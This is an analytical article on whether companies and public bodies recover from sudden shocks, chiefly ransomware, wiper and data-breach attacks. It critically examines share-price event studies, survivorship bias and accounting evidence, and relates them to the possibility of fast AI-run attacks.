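# Whether organisations recover from sudden catastrophic shocks, and what that means for fast AI attacks

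## What counts as recovery

Organisational recovery is the return of a company, public body or charity to its normal standing after a sudden shock such as a cyberattack, fire, flood or earthquake. The shock may be over in minutes, but its effects can last for weeks or decades, and researchers disagree about how often they last for decades. This disagreement now matters for AI-run attacks, which are cyberattacks in which AI agents carry out most steps without a person directing each one. Such an attack can be very fast, but speed alone is weak evidence of how the victim will be doing five years later.

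Anecdotes suggest that large firms recover from cyberattacks, while some small ones become insolvent. The British retailer Marks & Spencer suffered a severe attack in 2025. In the six months to 26 September 2026, its adjusted profit before tax was £403.2 million, more than double the level depressed by the attack, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *M&S Profit Rebounds from Cyberattack but Clothing Drags on Recovery* (2026). ZEGO, a Bavarian textile-finishing company with around 60 employees, lost almost six weeks of production to an attack at the end of March 2026 and then filed for insolvency, as CircleID's *ZEGO's Cyberattack Pushes Bavarian Textile Firm Into Insolvency* reports.

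The research is no more settled. *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?* (Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore, 2026) describes a "consensus gap" among earlier studies of share prices, some of which found heavy losses, some no significant reaction and some gains. NTU (2026), a university in Singapore, says that share prices fall after a data breach but tend to recover within days. A literature review in *The Economic Impact of DeFi Crime Events on Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)* (2025) cites work that found no significant effect on share performance up to five years later. By contrast, *Discerning Cyber Risk* (2026), an analysis of nearly 3,000 US listed firms, reports sustained harm to shareholder value. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it comes from people using "recovered" to mean different things: a share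 price back where it stood last week, sales back where they stood last year, or a firm that still exists.

### The attack, the outage and the loss

Two kinds of malicious software matter most here. Ransomware locks an organisation's data so that the attacker can demand payment for unlocking it. *Ransomware Risk Management* (Souppaya, Barker and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, adds that attackers may also steal the data and charge for keeping it private. The guide notes that the theft of card numbers or trade secrets can go unnoticed for a long time, while ransomware threatens the victim's operations at once and the victim knows it.

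A wiper destroys data and leaves no means of getting it back from the attacker. *Handling Destructive Malware*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, uses the broader term "destructive malware" for any code designed to destroy data. The *Wiper Attack/Response Playbook* (2026), from Belgium's national cybersecurity centre (CCB), explains that a wiper's victim has nobody to negotiate with and nothing to decrypt, so backups are the only way to recover the data. The distinction between wipers and ransomware has become less clear. The same playbook notes that Anubis, a criminal ransomware service, added a mode in 2025 that destroys files outright. In July 2026 a hacker wiped Romania's entire land registry database after an extortion attempt failed (Cimpanu, 2026, *Hacker wipes Romania's entire land registry database*).

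The attack window is the time from an attacker's first action inside a system to the last harmful one. The outage is the time during which the organisation cannot do its normal work. The two can differ enormously in length. *Bending the Curve* (2026), which applies ideas from epidemiology to ransomware, breaks real incidents into milestones such as the first known compromise, the moment of recognition and the start of visible disruption. For SolarWinds, the 2020 campaign that spread through a widely used network-management product, it puts the exposed period at months, followed by a long effort to evict the intruders. A short-window attack has a window of minutes to a few days, however long its effects last. An attack that locks every file in one night does not qualify if the intruders had already spent six weeks inside the network.

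A one-off loss is a single loss of sales or profit, or a single repair cost, after which the organisation returns to the path it would have followed without the shock. A lasting loss is a gap below that path that remains years later. Exit is the end of an organisation as an independent going concern, through closure, liquidation or forced sale. Insolvency alone does not count as exit. ZEGO, for example, has a provisional administrator and intends to keep trading while it restructures. Some organisations, such as a state land registry, cannot exit in any ordinary sense. Lasting damage there would have to show up in the service itself, as slower property transfers or as records that nobody can reconstruct.

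### Three paths, and what to measure them against

After a shock, an organisation can return to the path it would have followed without the shock (its counterfactual path), settle on a permanently lower one, or exit. Most of the difficulty in this subject arises because nobody can observe the counterfactual path.

The level before the shock is usually a bad benchmark for recovery, because the organisation might have grown or shrunk anyway. Suppose a firm has sales of 100 in a market where similar firms grow by 5% a year, and an attack knocks its sales down. If they are back at 100 three years later, managers may well announce a full recovery, but the firm is still 14% short of the roughly 116 it would have reached without the attack. If the market had shrunk by 5% a year instead, the firm would have had sales of about 86 after three years even without the attack, so reaching 86 would count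 as a full recovery.

Marks & Spencer's results of November 2026 show how much this choice matters. Profit was more than double that of the year of the attack, but lower than two years earlier because strong food sales did not fully offset weak clothing sales. The two-year fall led Van Rompaey (2026) to the headline *Marks & Spencer not yet fully recovered from cyberattack*. Yet Singsit (2026), in *M&S sales jump 16.2% in H1 as fashion gains share*, reported from the same results that the fashion, home and beauty business had outpaced a declining market. If clothing retailers in general were selling less, some of the two-year fall would have happened without the attack, and the old profit level is too demanding a standard. Rivals are a better comparison than the company's own past, although market share gained after an attack may be only the share that the attack took away.

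Growth figures for whole economies can be similarly misleading, because they can look healthy in a country that has become poorer. *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* (2021) explains that gross domestic product counts rebuilding after a disaster as output but does not subtract the buildings and machines that were destroyed. The paper locates the long-run cost in the opportunity cost, which is what the same labour and money would have produced if they had not been needed for repairs. Similarly, a company that replaces its wiped servers may get better machines, but it would have replaced the old ones eventually, and until then it loses the use of the money.

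The first path is easy to confuse with the second on a chart. To get back to its counterfactual path, an organisation has to grow faster than normal for a while. If it only resumes its usual rate of growth, it stays permanently below the old path, even though every annual report shows respectable growth. In *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth*, a study of 6,700 tropical cyclones, Hsiang and Jina (2014) draw the same distinction for national incomes. In "recovery to trend", a spell of unusually high growth closes the gap, while in "no recovery", output keeps growing but stays below its earlier trajectory. They found the second pattern, and they add that such losses build up too gradually for a casual observer to notice. For example, growth that is half a percentage point below normal for fifteen years leaves income about 7% lower than it would have been,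 without any single year looking like a disaster.

Hsiang and Jina also list two more optimistic hypotheses from the earlier literature. Under "creative destruction", a disaster stimulates growth through new demand, aid or innovation. Under "build back better", modern replacements for old equipment eventually lift output above the old trend. Hsiang and Jina's data contradict the idea that cyclones stimulate growth, though *Catastrophic natural disasters and economic growth*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, finds long-run harm only from extremely large disasters. A company could conceivably benefit from an attack that forced it to replace a computer system after managers had put off doing so for ten years. That outcome doesn't need a separate path here because it can be treated as a lasting loss with a negative value. Exit does need its own path because companies can close,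 while countries generally do not.

### Putting a number on the loss

Let Cₜ be the output that the organisation would have had in year t without the shock, Aₜ its actual output in that year, and r the yearly discount rate. The total loss is the sum of the yearly gaps, with later gaps counting for less:

L = Σₜ (Cₜ − Aₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

Discounting reflects the return that money in hand can earn. At a rate of 8%, a loss of 1 incurred a year from now counts as 1/1.08, or about 0.93, today.

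Splitting the total requires a date T by which the repairs are finished and normal work has resumed. The terms up to T are the one-off part, and the terms after T are the lasting part. If the organisation is back on its counterfactual path by T, the lasting part is zero. If it has closed, Aₜ is zero from then on and the gap equals Cₜ. Choosing T takes judgement, because a date set too early makes slow repairs look like permanent damage.

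If a firm with sales of 100 a year stops completely for four weeks and then returns to its old path, it loses 4/52 of a year's sales once, or about 7.7. If a second firm of the same size never stops but permanently loses 1% of its sales, perhaps because a few customers left, it loses 1 every year. Discounted at 8%, that permanent loss has a present value of 1/0.08, or 12.5. The second firm's loss is about 60% larger than the first's, though it would barely show in its accounts.

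| What happens to a firm with sales of 100 a year | Discounted loss of sales at 8% |
|---|---|
| Complete stop for four weeks, then full return | 7.7 |
| Sales 1% lower for five years, then full return | 4.0 |
| Sales 5% lower for three years, then full return | 12.9 |
| Sales 1% lower permanently | 12.5 |
| Exit | 1,250 |

The result depends on how long the loss lasts. A 1% gap has to last a little over twelve years to outweigh the four-week stop, and few studies follow firms for that long. The two losses are equal at a discount rate of about 13%, and above that the four-week stop is worse. Growth makes the permanent loss larger. If the firm would have grown by 2% a year, a permanent 1% gap grows with it and amounts to 16.7% of a year's output.

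Lost sales also only roughly measure what the owners lose. A firm that sells less buys fewer materials, so lost profit is smaller than lost sales in both cases. Customers who could not order during the outage may order afterwards, which reduces the one-off loss of 7.7 but not the 12.5. Repair bills add to the one-off loss.

The figure for exit is far larger than the others. A 1% chance of exit carries an expected loss of 12.5, the same as a certain and permanent 1% fall in sales. So even if nearly every victim of an attack recovers well, most of the expected damage could still come from the few that close. Society loses less than the firm does when a firm closes, because customers can go to competitors and staff can find other jobs, provided the competitors are still working.

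### Estimating a path that nobody saw

Researchers cannot observe the counterfactual, so they estimate it from similar organisations that escaped the shock. The usual method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the before-and-after change in those organisations from the change in the organisations that suffered the shock. Suppose average profit rises from 50 to 51 at the attacked firms and from 40 to 43 at the comparison firms. The estimated effect of the attack is 1 minus 3, a loss of 2. Either simpler comparison would miss this loss, because the attacked firms' profit rose by 1 and was still higher than the comparison firms' profit in the later year, 51 against 43. Difference-in-differences removes the permanent gap in size between the groups and the effect of whatever happened to both, such as a recession.

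Mutallimov and colleagues applied this approach to the quarterly accounts of US listed companies. They paired each attacked firm with the firm in the same broad industry that was closest in size and profitability over the year before the incident, and followed both from four quarters before it to four quarters after. The comparison depends on the assumption that the two firms would have moved in parallel without the attack. They checked the quarters before the incident and found no significant differences in how assets, liabilities or income moved. That is reassuring, but nobody can run the same check on the quarters after the incident, when the assumption matters.

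Matching firms within an industry can also bias the estimate, because the comparison firm may be a competitor. If customers leave the victim for that competitor, the competitor's sales rise and the method overstates the victim's loss. If the attack also hurts the comparison firm, for example through a shared supplier, the method understates the loss. Event studies, which measure how a share price moved around a date beyond what the market explains, can have the same problem because they use the stock market as the counterfactual. The problem is worst when a shock hits nearly every firm at once, because few unaffected firms are left for comparison. With only four quarters of data, researchers also can't distinguish a permanent loss from one that takes two years to recover from.

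### The firms missing from the data

Survivorship bias arises when failures drop out of a data set, so the remaining cases look healthier than the whole group was. Suppose attacks strike 100 identical firms. Ninety return fully to the output they would have had without the attack, and ten close. A researcher who includes only firms with accounts from two years later will find ninety recovered firms and may report that attacks do no lasting harm. But average output across all 100 firms is 10% below what it would have been, and the researcher misses this loss because the ten closed firms no longer file accounts.

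Real studies face the same problem in a milder form. Mutallimov and colleagues began with 484 incidents and required at least two quarterly filings before each incident and two after it. That rule removed 116 incidents, nearly a quarter. Some of those companies may have been listed too recently to have enough earlier filings. Others may have gone bankrupt or been acquired, and the paper gives no count of how many failed. The rule is reasonable, since measuring a change requires data from before and after it, but it limits the estimates to companies that kept filing after the incident. The sample also includes only listed companies, so it would have excluded a firm of ZEGO's size.

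News coverage has the opposite bias. A 60-person company that loses a week to ransomware and carries on is less likely to be reported than one that files for insolvency. Exits also have to be compared with a counterfactual, because some firms were already failing. Fasana, a German napkin maker with 240 employees, filed for insolvency after an attack in May 2025, but it had changed owners only that March, and Paganini (2025), in *A ransomware attack pushed the German napkin firm Fasana into insolvency*, judged that the attack had probably worsened existing financial troubles. If such a firm would have closed a year later anyway, the attack removed one year of output, and Cₜ in the formula drops to zero after that year. Treating the lost output as permanent would overstate the damage many times over.

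## What share prices show

Judging recovery from company accounts takes years and misses the firms that close in the meantime. Share prices partly avoid both problems, because they depend on the profits that investors expect a company to make in future. If investors hear of an attack and expect it to drive away customers for a decade, the share price should fall that day. The fall is then the investors' estimate of the total discounted loss, L, measured in profit instead of sales.

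However, the price reflects only the total loss, not when the losses will come. The firm with sales of 100 a year that stops for four weeks loses sales of 7.7. If 30% of those sales would have been profit and all its shares together are worth 150, the lost profit is about 2.3, or 1.5% of the value of the shares. A permanent 1.5% cut in profits would lower the price by the same amount. So a small fall in the price cannot show that the damage will be brief. But if investors judge correctly, a company whose shares lose 1% has not lost much more than 1% of the value of its future profits.

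### How an event study works

Finance researchers have used event studies for decades. *Econometrics of Event Studies* (Kothari and Warner, 2006) counted 565 papers with event-study results in five leading journals between 1974 and 2000.

The researcher begins by fixing the event date. For cyberattacks this is nearly always the day on which the public learned of the attack, which may be months after the intruders got in. The next step is to estimate the share's normal return, usually from several months of daily prices before the event. In the simplest version, the market model, the return on share i on day t depends on the market's return that day, Rₘₜ:

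Rᵢₜ = αᵢ + βᵢRₘₜ + εᵢₜ

Here β measures how strongly the share moves with the market, α is its average drift, and ε is whatever the market does not explain. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the estimated normal one:

ARᵢₜ = Rᵢₜ − (αᵢ + βᵢRₘₜ)

If a share with a β of 1.2 and no drift falls by 3% on a day when the market falls by 1%, its normal return was −1.2% and its abnormal return is −1.8%. Adding up the abnormal returns over a window of days gives the cumulative abnormal return:

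CARᵢ = Σₜ ARᵢₜ

For windows of a year or more, many researchers prefer the buy-and-hold abnormal return. It compares what an investor would have earned by holding the share throughout with the result of holding a benchmark, such as a similar company or a group of them, whose return on day t is Bₜ:

BHARᵢ = Πₜ (1 + Rᵢₜ) − Πₜ (1 + Bₜ)

The two measures differ because percentages compound. If a share loses 10% one day and gains 10% the next while the benchmark does not move, the cumulative abnormal return is zero, but the investor has lost 1%. The difference rarely matters over three days, but it can over a year.

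Finally, the researcher averages the result across all the firms and divides the average by its standard error, which is roughly how much the average would differ from zero by chance. By convention, a ratio of about two or more counts as statistically significant.

### The first days after the news

The largest of the cyberattack studies, *HACKED* (Akyildirim, Conlon and colleagues, 2023), found a very small effect. It examined 1,716 cyberattacks and privacy violations at listed companies in many countries between 2011 and 2022. Returns were 0.25% lower in the day after the news, and the effect reversed in about two weeks. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with each event dated six months too late, and found no effect. After severe incidents, returns were 0.32% lower and were still significantly low two weeks later. Before 2016 there was no significant effect.

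"Reversed" may be too strong, because the paper tracks daily returns, and its detailed results describe average returns going back to their earlier level after about ten trading days. A share with normal returns has stopped falling, but it regains its lost value only if its returns are above normal for a while, just as a firm has to grow faster than usual to get back to its old path. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues found that abnormal returns were negative for up to three days after an incident and then stayed around zero, which they explicitly decline to call a price recovery.

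The average also mixes very different events. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, studied attacks on US listed companies from 2005 to 2014 and found an average cumulative abnormal return of −0.76% over three days. Shares in companies that lost personal financial data, such as bank details or social security numbers, fell by 1.12%, an average of about $607 million per company. Other attacks had no significant effect. The fall was worse for firms that had suffered another attack within a year, and about six percentage points worse for firms whose boards showed no visible attention to managing risk.

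Individual companies can lose far more than the average. When the US retailer Target disclosed the theft of data on almost 70 million customers in December 2013, its shares fell 2.2% that day, a loss of about $890 million. In September 2017, the credit-reporting company Equifax disclosed that hackers had accessed the data of about 143 million people. Its shares were down 33% two weeks later, according to Akyildirim and colleagues, while Kamiya and colleagues put the loss at almost a quarter after two months. A three-day window would have missed part of that fall, because investors only gradually learned how bad the breach was.

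*Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* (Tosun, 2021) compares 58 large US companies that had a first-time, officially confirmed breach with 111 similar companies that had not been attacked. On the day after the news, the breached companies' returns were 0.88 percentage points lower than the comparison group's. Their cumulative abnormal return over the days around the announcement was about −2%.

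Even these modest losses are less statistically secure than they look. Victims tend to resemble each other, so their shares move together, and bad news makes prices more volatile. The usual tests ignore both problems. Maréchal and colleagues corrected for them in a sample of 167 incidents from 2012 to 2022. Their average loss, about 0.8% over three days, was almost the same as that of Kamiya and colleagues, but the ratio of the loss to its standard error dropped from around two or a little more to 1.2 at best, so luck could easily explain the loss. Data breaches still stood out, with a loss of about 1.3%. Maréchal and colleagues also single out health care, with a loss of 5.2%, though the ratio there was only 1.6.

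All four studies found that share prices fell, by between 0.25% and 2%, and a statistically insignificant result is only weak evidence of no effect. Investors usually seem to expect an attack to cost a large listed company about 1% of its value, and more if it has lost customers' financial data. If they are right, the typical large victim does not suffer a lasting loss of 5 or 10% of its profits.

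### Ransomware

*Is Ransomware an Economically Distinct Attack Type?*, by Gurjar, Manatova and colleagues, tested whether ransomware hurts shareholders more than data theft, using 44 attacks on listed companies between 2016 and 2024. It might, because ransomware stops the company's own work and may force it to pay, whereas much of the harm from stolen customer records falls on the customers. The average three-day cumulative abnormal return was −0.16%, and chance alone would produce a figure at least that far from zero about a third of the time. Over longer windows, of five to eleven days, the average was positive.

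The results differed by industry. Ten manufacturers, among them Boeing, Toyota and Garmin, lost about 2% over three days, perhaps because investors worried about idle factories. Eighteen technology and communications firms gained nearly 7% over eleven days. Ransomware is unlikely to have caused that gain, and Gurjar and colleagues note that technology shares were already rising strongly. If a sector-wide rise can distort the results this much, the 2% loss among ten manufacturers is also uncertain.

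*The Effect of Ransomware Disclosure on Stock Prices* (Biedova, 2025) also found no universal negative effect in the days after companies disclosed an attack. The effect depended on factors such as severity, media coverage and whether the disclosure was voluntary.

Comparitech, a website that reviews security products, compared 106 ransomware victims on the New York Stock Exchange with the NASDAQ index. On average, their shares fell by 0.8% and returned to the old price within four days. Six months later they were about 2% behind the index, but this is weak evidence of slow damage because the same shares had fallen 8% behind it in the six months before the attack. Companies that disclosed attacks before 2022 went on to beat the index by about 17%, while later victims trailed it by 12%. That difference probably has more to do with which industries investors favoured at the time than with ransomware.

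Even a costly outage may be too small relative to a company's value to show up in its share price. Gurjar and colleagues cite two casino companies that criminals attacked. Caesars paid a ransom of $15 million, while MGM refused to pay, spent nearly $10 million on recovery and reported about $100 million in lost business. MGM's total of about $110 million would be 0.2% of the value of a $58 billion company, the average size in Kamiya and colleagues' sample. If that company's share price has a volatility of 35% a year, excluding market-wide movements, it moves by about 2.2% on an ordinary day. An event study of a few dozen such firms has no realistic chance of detecting a 0.2% loss.

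### A year after the news

The main share-price evidence of lasting harm is a 2026 study by ISS STOXX and ISS-Corporate, two related companies that provide data and services to investors and businesses. According to Mishra, of ISS STOXX, the study covered 176 incidents reported between 2022 and 2024 by companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares. Their shares fell behind the index within a few days, and the gap widened unevenly to 4.86% after 251 trading days. ISS-Corporate sells cyber-risk scores, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

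The study included only incidents that affected at least 10,000 people, a number companies report when they notify US states of a data breach. It therefore mostly covers stolen personal data. It would include a slow data theft that never interrupted a hospital group's work, but not an attack that shut all of a chemicals company's factories for a month and exposed few personal records.

The comparison group was the whole index, with every company counting equally, rather than firms of similar size or risk. Finance and health care accounted for 58% of the incidents, so a bad year for banks could look like the effect of hacking. ISS partly addressed this by also comparing victims with their own sector, and the gaps after 251 days were even larger, at 6.1% in finance and 6.9% in health care. By day 299 the gap had shrunk to 2.1% in health care but grown to 8% in finance. Even within a sector,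 companies can differ greatly. Finance includes both regional banks and global payments companies, and their shares can move very differently.

The larger difficulty is that share prices move a lot in a year for reasons unrelated to any attack. Suppose again that each firm's own volatility is 35% a year. That is not a pessimistic assumption, since Kothari and Warner's average for all US listed firms from 1990 to 2002 works out at over 80% a year, although it includes market movements and many tiny companies. Averaging over 176 independent firms reduces the standard error to 35/√176, or about 2.6 percentage points. The gap of 4.86 points is less than twice that. The evidence is weaker at every earlier date.

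| Trading days after disclosure | Gap behind the index (points) | Standard error at 35% volatility (points) | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 101 | 2.59 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 151 | 1.59 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 201 | 2.84 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 251 | 4.86 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 299 | 3.96 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

These standard errors are too small, because they are calculated as if the firms' abnormal returns were independent. If the average correlation between the abnormal returns of any two of N firms is ρ, the true standard error is larger by a factor of √(1 + (N − 1)ρ). Kothari and Warner cite estimates of ρ of 0.02 to 0.03 for returns over a year. With 176 firms, a correlation of 0.02 more than doubles the standard error, to 5.6 points, which is larger than the gap. The victims cluster in two sectors and the same three years, so their average correlation is unlikely to be below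 0.02.

The headline figure may also be based on fewer than 176 firms. The study used share prices from 2022 to 2024, so a company that reported an incident in June 2024 had only about half a year of prices left. If incidents were spread evenly over the three years, about 117 had a full year of data, and the standard error at 251 days was 3.2 points even without any correlation. The mix of firms in the average also changes as the window lengthens, which could by itself widen or narrow the gap.

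Day 251 is also the day with the widest gap, and a gap that drifts at random will always be widest on some day. If the 176 firms were independent and there were no true effect, the victims would fall at least 4.86 points behind at some time in the 299 days in about 9% of samples. With a correlation of 0.02 between firms, this would happen in over 40% of samples.

Errors in estimating the normal return also grow with the window. The normal return on a single day is only about 0.05%, so getting a share's β badly wrong hardly affects a three-day result. Over a year in which the market rises by 10%, a β that is too high by 0.5 creates an apparent loss of five percentage points, as large as the ISS gap. In Kothari and Warner's illustration, researchers with a sample of six firms can detect a 10% abnormal return practically every time if it all comes on one known day. Even with 200 firms, they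 would detect it only about 65% of the time if it were spread over six months.

All this makes the ISS result uncertain but does not refute it. The victims were behind at every date from day 51 on, and in both of the large sectors. A 2018 study by Lending, Minnick and Schorno, cited by Maréchal and colleagues, also found a loss, with a buy-and-hold abnormal return of −3.5% in the year after a breach. But even if we generously assume that the firms are independent, the ISS data are consistent with a true loss of anywhere from roughly zero to 10%.

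It is odd that the gap grew so slowly. It was under 1% after 51 trading days, by which time investors had known about the incidents for more than two months. Investors may have underestimated the harm at first and corrected themselves as lawsuits and weak results came in. Or the gap may have little to do with the attacks. Share prices cannot show which explanation is right, but later profits might.

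Findings of no lasting harm are open to the same doubts. Tosun found no significant effect on victims' market value after one, three or five years, but this doesn't prove that they fully recovered. With 58 firms and annual volatility of 35%, the standard error after five years is about 10 percentage points, before adding any noise from the comparison firms, so a permanent loss of 10% of a company's value would usually go undetected.

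### Recoverers and non-recoverers

Advisers on crisis management often quote a much more dramatic result. In 1996 Rory Knight and Deborah Pretty, of Templeton College, Oxford, wrote a briefing on corporate catastrophes commissioned by the insurance broker Sedgwick. They divided the companies into "recoverers" and "non-recoverers". *Insurance not the disaster cure-all*, an *Irish Times* article by Diamond, a director of a Sedgwick company, gives the figures. Recoverers' shares fell about 5% at first but were 5% above their starting point by the fiftieth trading day. Non-recoverers' shares fell 11% at first and were down by almost 15% up to a year later. The briefing attributed the difference mainly to how well managers had handled the aftermath.

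The evidence was thin. The journal version, *Corporate Catastrophes, Stock Returns, and Trading Volume* (Knight and Pretty, 1999), covers 15 catastrophes and calls its findings preliminary. Later work found the same pattern in other events. *Protecting Value in the Face of Mass Fatality Events* (2005), by Oxford Metrica, a consultancy that Knight chaired, found a gap between recoverers and non-recoverers after a year of 25 points for crises in general and 50 points for air crashes, explosions and other events with many deaths. *To Survive or Thrive*, by Marsh, another insurance broker, has a similar chart, in which recoverers are up 5% and non-recoverers down 12% after about 250 trading days.

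The names of the groups imply that the researchers sorted companies by how their shares had performed. If so, a gap was certain to appear even if the catastrophes had no effect. Suppose each company's return relative to the market over the following year is random, with a normal distribution centred on zero and a standard deviation of σ. If companies are then grouped by whether their return was above or below zero, the average winner will be up about 0.8σ and the average loser down about 0.8σ, a gap of 1.6σ. At a volatility of 35%, that gap is 56 points, more than either of Oxford Metrica's gaps. A volatility of only 16% is enough to produce a gap of 25 points.

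Oxford Metrica says the two groups have the statistical characteristics of separate distributions, but cutting any single bell curve in half also produces two groups with very different averages. A fair test would be to check whether the unsorted returns form two distinct humps, and 15 cases are far too few for that. It would be better to sort companies by something known at the start, such as whether the chief executive spoke to victims' families within a day, and then see how their shares perform. Judging the quality of management afterwards is risky, because a chief executive tends to look decisive once the company's share price has recovered. Oxford Metrica concedes that in some cases it is hard to judge objectively how compassionate, honest or courageous managers were.

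One comparison in that report does avoid sorting companies by outcome. By the end of the year after an air crash, shares in airlines and other companies that used Kenyon, a firm specialising in the aftermath of disasters, were 40% ahead of shares in those that did not. However, the analysis, which Kenyon's staff supported, covered only twelve listed companies, six in each group. Assuming 35% volatility, the standard error of the difference is about 20 points, which makes the gap borderline significant, and airline shares are often more volatile than that. The companies that hired Kenyon may also have already been richer or better run.

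Some of the difference between the groups may be real but have little to do with leadership. Kippenberger (1999), in *Measuring the effect*, notes that non-recoverers were more often companies whose catastrophes had killed many people, or whose managers were responsible for the accident or for safety lapses. Such companies face larger claims and lose more trust however well they behave afterwards.

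*Respecting the Grey Swan*, Pretty's later report for the insurance broker Aon, found that more than 10% of reputation crises destroyed over half of the company's shareholder value. The data cover 300 crises over 40 years, according to Resilience First (2021), an organisation that promotes business resilience. Chance explains this finding less easily, because at a volatility of 35%, luck alone would halve a company's value relative to the market in a year only about 4% of the time. Hindsight could still inflate the 10% figure, since people are more likely to remember an episode as a crisis if it ended badly. But a small group of very heavy losers is plausible, and an average fall of 1% could easily hide it.

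### What a share price leaves out

Most organisations that suffer attacks have no share price. In a database of 2,119 ransomware attacks on critical infrastructure, Gurjar and colleagues found only 55 that involved listed companies. Government facilities made up 23% of the victims, health care 19% and education 15%. Listed companies are also the victims most likely to survive, because they tend to be large and can usually borrow. Kamiya and colleagues report that hardly any of the attacked firms in their sample were short of finance beforehand. A small private firm such as ZEGO does not have the same advantages.

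A share price also measures only what the owners lose. When Equifax lost the data of 143 million people, its shareholders bore the damage to the company, but much of the risk of identity theft fell on people who owned no Equifax shares. The share price reflects those people's losses only to the extent that courts, regulators or departing customers cost the company money. A system failure at a hospital company could delay thousands of operations and hardly affect the company's value.

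Insurance and public money also hide losses. If an insurer pays a $50 million claim in full, the victim's share price may not move, although somebody has still lost $50 million. Some of the cost may appear in the insurer's share price, but a large insurer can absorb many such claims before investors notice. If a government rebuilds a company's systems or guarantees its loans, the company's share price may not move either, and taxpayers' losses do not appear in any share price.

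## What company accounts show

A company's accounts, unlike its share price, show what happened to its sales, profits and debts after an attack, and when. They might therefore explain why some victims' shares appeared to keep falling further behind in the year after a data breach.

Mutallimov and colleagues followed 338 attacks on US listed companies through quarterly accounts from 2014 to 2025, pairing each victim with a similar company. Of the attacks, 178 were data breaches, 139 were ransomware and 21 were of other kinds. The victims were large, with median assets of $5.8 billion. The researchers use "quarter 0" for the quarter in which an attack became public. They measure every change from the quarter before that, relative to the change at the comparison companies.

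### Borrowing after breaches, weaker profits after ransomware

After a data breach, companies borrowed and invested. By quarter 3, their liabilities (everything they owed) were about 13% higher and their assets were about 7% higher. For a company with the median victim's balance sheet, that is roughly $330 million more in liabilities and $390 million more in assets, so companies apparently used the borrowed money to buy assets and not just to cover losses. Operating income, the profit from ordinary business before interest and tax, did not fall much.

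After ransomware attacks, victims' balance sheets barely changed, but their pre-tax income was significantly lower in quarters 2 and 3, and their operating income was significantly lower in quarters 3 and 4. In quarter 3, customers owed them about 11% less for goods and services already supplied, and in quarter 4 about 16% less, which suggests that the victims were sending fewer or smaller invoices.

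| Quarter | Liabilities after a breach | Liabilities after ransomware | Operating income after a breach | Operating income after ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +6.3%* | −2.9% | +1.9 | −1.6 |
| 1 | +10.6%* | −1.1% | +1.1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | +12.7%* | +0.6% | +4.2* | −2.2 |
| 3 | +12.9%* | −2.3% | +0.8 | −5.1* |
| 4 | +12.6%* | −6.7% | −0.3 | −4.8* |

*An asterisk marks estimates that are significant at the 5% level. The operating income figures are on a transformed scale and are not percentages.*

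Mutallimov and colleagues attribute the borrowing after breaches to repairs and system upgrades, but those can't be the whole explanation. By quarter 4 the breached companies also held 19% more inventory, their cost of goods sold was up 27%, and their customers owed them 39% more. Buying better security software gives a company no reason to stock more goods. The companies seem to have been expanding, perhaps through acquisitions, and the expansion may have begun before the breach. Their assets had already grown by about 15% relative to the comparison companies over the three quarters up to the baseline, more than they grew afterwards. That estimate is not statistically significant, but its standard error is 12 points, so the test could easily miss a real trend.

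### Why the loss appears late

The estimates for ransomware show profit falling less in quarter 0 than in later quarters, which suggests that the outage is not the main source of damage. A company that stops work for four weeks loses almost a third of that quarter's sales, so if the outage caused most of the damage, profit should fall most in quarter 0 and then recover.

One explanation is that companies book some costs long after an attack. Mutallimov and colleagues cite research on banks that found an average of 184 days between the discovery of an incident and its recognition in the accounts. During that time the company works out what the attack has cost, and lawyers and regulators settle claims. The attacks in the sample became public about halfway through quarter 0 on average, so a delay of 184 days would end in quarter 2. That fits the timing of the fall in pre-tax income, but operating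 income was lowest in quarters 3 and 4, about seven to thirteen months after the news.

Mutallimov and colleagues also point to filing deadlines, which give US companies 45 days after the end of a quarter and 90 days after the end of a year to report. This is less convincing, because a late report delays when the public learns of a loss, but the company still assigns lost sales to the quarter in which it lost them.

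Late booking also doesn't explain why customers owed the victims less money nine months or a year later. Customers leaving as their contracts came up for renewal would explain it, and that would be the start of a lasting loss. But the timing is uncertain, because the estimate for operating income in quarter 0 has a standard error of about 2, so the true fall could have been as large then as in quarter 3.

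### How much profit did the victims lose?

Researchers often take logarithms of sums of money so that they can read changes as percentages. Negative numbers have no logarithm, though, and operating income was negative in a quarter of the company-quarters in the data. Mutallimov and colleagues therefore used the inverse hyperbolic sine:

asinh(y) = ln(y + √(y² + 1))

For a large profit this function behaves like a logarithm, and for a large loss it behaves like a negative logarithm. It jumps by a huge amount when a company crosses from profit to loss, even if little money is involved.

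| Change in quarterly operating income | Change in asinh, measured in dollars |
|---|---|
| $40 million profit to $20 million profit | −0.7 |
| $40 million profit to $1 million profit | −3.7 |
| $1 million profit to $1 million loss | −29.0 |
| $40 million profit to $40 million loss | −36.4 |

The estimate of −5.1 for quarter 3 is much more likely to reflect a minority of victims moving from profit to loss than a 99% fall in operating income, which is what it would mean if read as a logarithm. The estimate would be about −5 if one victim in seven went from a profit of $40 million, about the median, to a loss of $40 million, and nothing changed at the others. It would also be about −5 if slightly more than one in six went from a profit of $1 million to a loss of $1 million, a trivial sum for companies of this size. So the result is evidence that ransomware pushed more companies into loss, but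 we can learn almost nothing from it about how much money they lost.

Revenue would be easier to interpret because it doesn't go below zero. In a separate year-on-year comparison, ransomware victims' revenue was down about 13%, but that estimate is based on 58 observations, including the comparison companies. It also compares quarter 4 with quarter 0, when the attack was already public. The four comparisons with quarters before the attack were not statistically significant and ranged from a fall of about 12% to a rise of about 35%.

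Some of the significant results may be due to chance. The paper's main breakdown by type of attack gives 55 estimates for ransomware, covering eleven items from the accounts over five quarters. If ransomware had no effect, about three of these would be significant at the 5% level. Six were, all in the direction of harm and all in three closely related items. That is more than chance would usually produce, but not overwhelmingly more.

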